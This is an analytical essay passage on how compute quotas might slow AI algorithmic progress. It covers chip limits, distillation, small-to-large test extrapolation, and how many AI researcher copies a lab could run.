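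Some inventions need many chips but few operations. The tests of ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across chips, used a negligible number of operations on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. An operations quota would hardly have affected them, but a limit of eight chips would have stopped the tests as the inventors ran them. A regulator who wanted to slow such methods would have to limit the number of chips that work together as well as their total operations.

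Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can also benefit from the leaders' research by copying published methods, training on a leading model's answers (distillation), following rumors, studying a model's behavior to work out how its makers built it, or just finding out that something is possible. They mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. MiniMax did spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, as one would expect of a company that skipped some experiments, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

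One well-supplied laboratory outside the quota could therefore do the compute-intensive searching for everyone inside it. The total cap would still limit how many AI researchers members could run and how large their models could grow, but it would no longer limit their supply of new methods. Secrecy would help prevent this, but the same regulator may be asking laboratories to be more open about how fast their algorithms improve.

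### Where a quota would bite

A quota would probably most restrict tests of whether a trick found in a small model still works in a large one. In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson treats this as a central point of dispute about an intelligence explosion. If the most important improvements show their value only at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the move to Transformers, no number of small tests can replace a large one.

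Suppose the example laboratory screens 1,000 ideas a year at 10²¹ operations each, tests the best 100 at 10²³ each, and confirms the most promising at 10²⁵ each. The first two stages together take 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Before the cut, the laboratory has 4 × 10²⁶ operations for experiments, enough for all of the early tests and 38 confirmations. After the cut, it has 10²⁶, enough for the same early tests but only eight confirmations. The researchers have as many promising ideas as before but are much less certain which to build into the next model. They could use unconfirmed ideas, and sometimes that would work, but a mistake might waste a run of 10²⁶ operations.

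How much a quota would slow the search depends on how well small tests predict the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu include a term for this. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a laboratory can run 1,000 of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. Better prediction of this kind, by human or AI researchers, would weaken a quota more than almost any other advance. The regulator might not notice, since the meters would show nothing unusual.

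The quota would also limit how many copies of an AI researcher could run at once. This matters most in the scenario that worries governments, in which a company suddenly has a model as good as its best staff and wants to run a million copies. At four to a chip, a million copies need 250,000 chips. A research quota of 10,000 chip-years allows about 40,000 copies if the laboratory gives up experiments, and 8,000 if it keeps the split above. Going from 8,000 to a million would require a 125-fold gain in efficiency, which would take more than five years at 2.5 times a year. Progress could be faster with the AI researchers' help, or slower because there were so few of them.

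Finally, a quota would affect what each AI researcher can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Between 2023 and 2025 this length doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli uses an estimate that 46 percent of the growth came from better algorithms and the rest from more computing. If a quota stopped training runs from growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would lengthen to about 285 days. People would then remain essential to the longest research projects for roughly twice as long, and more licensed computing would not speed up their work.
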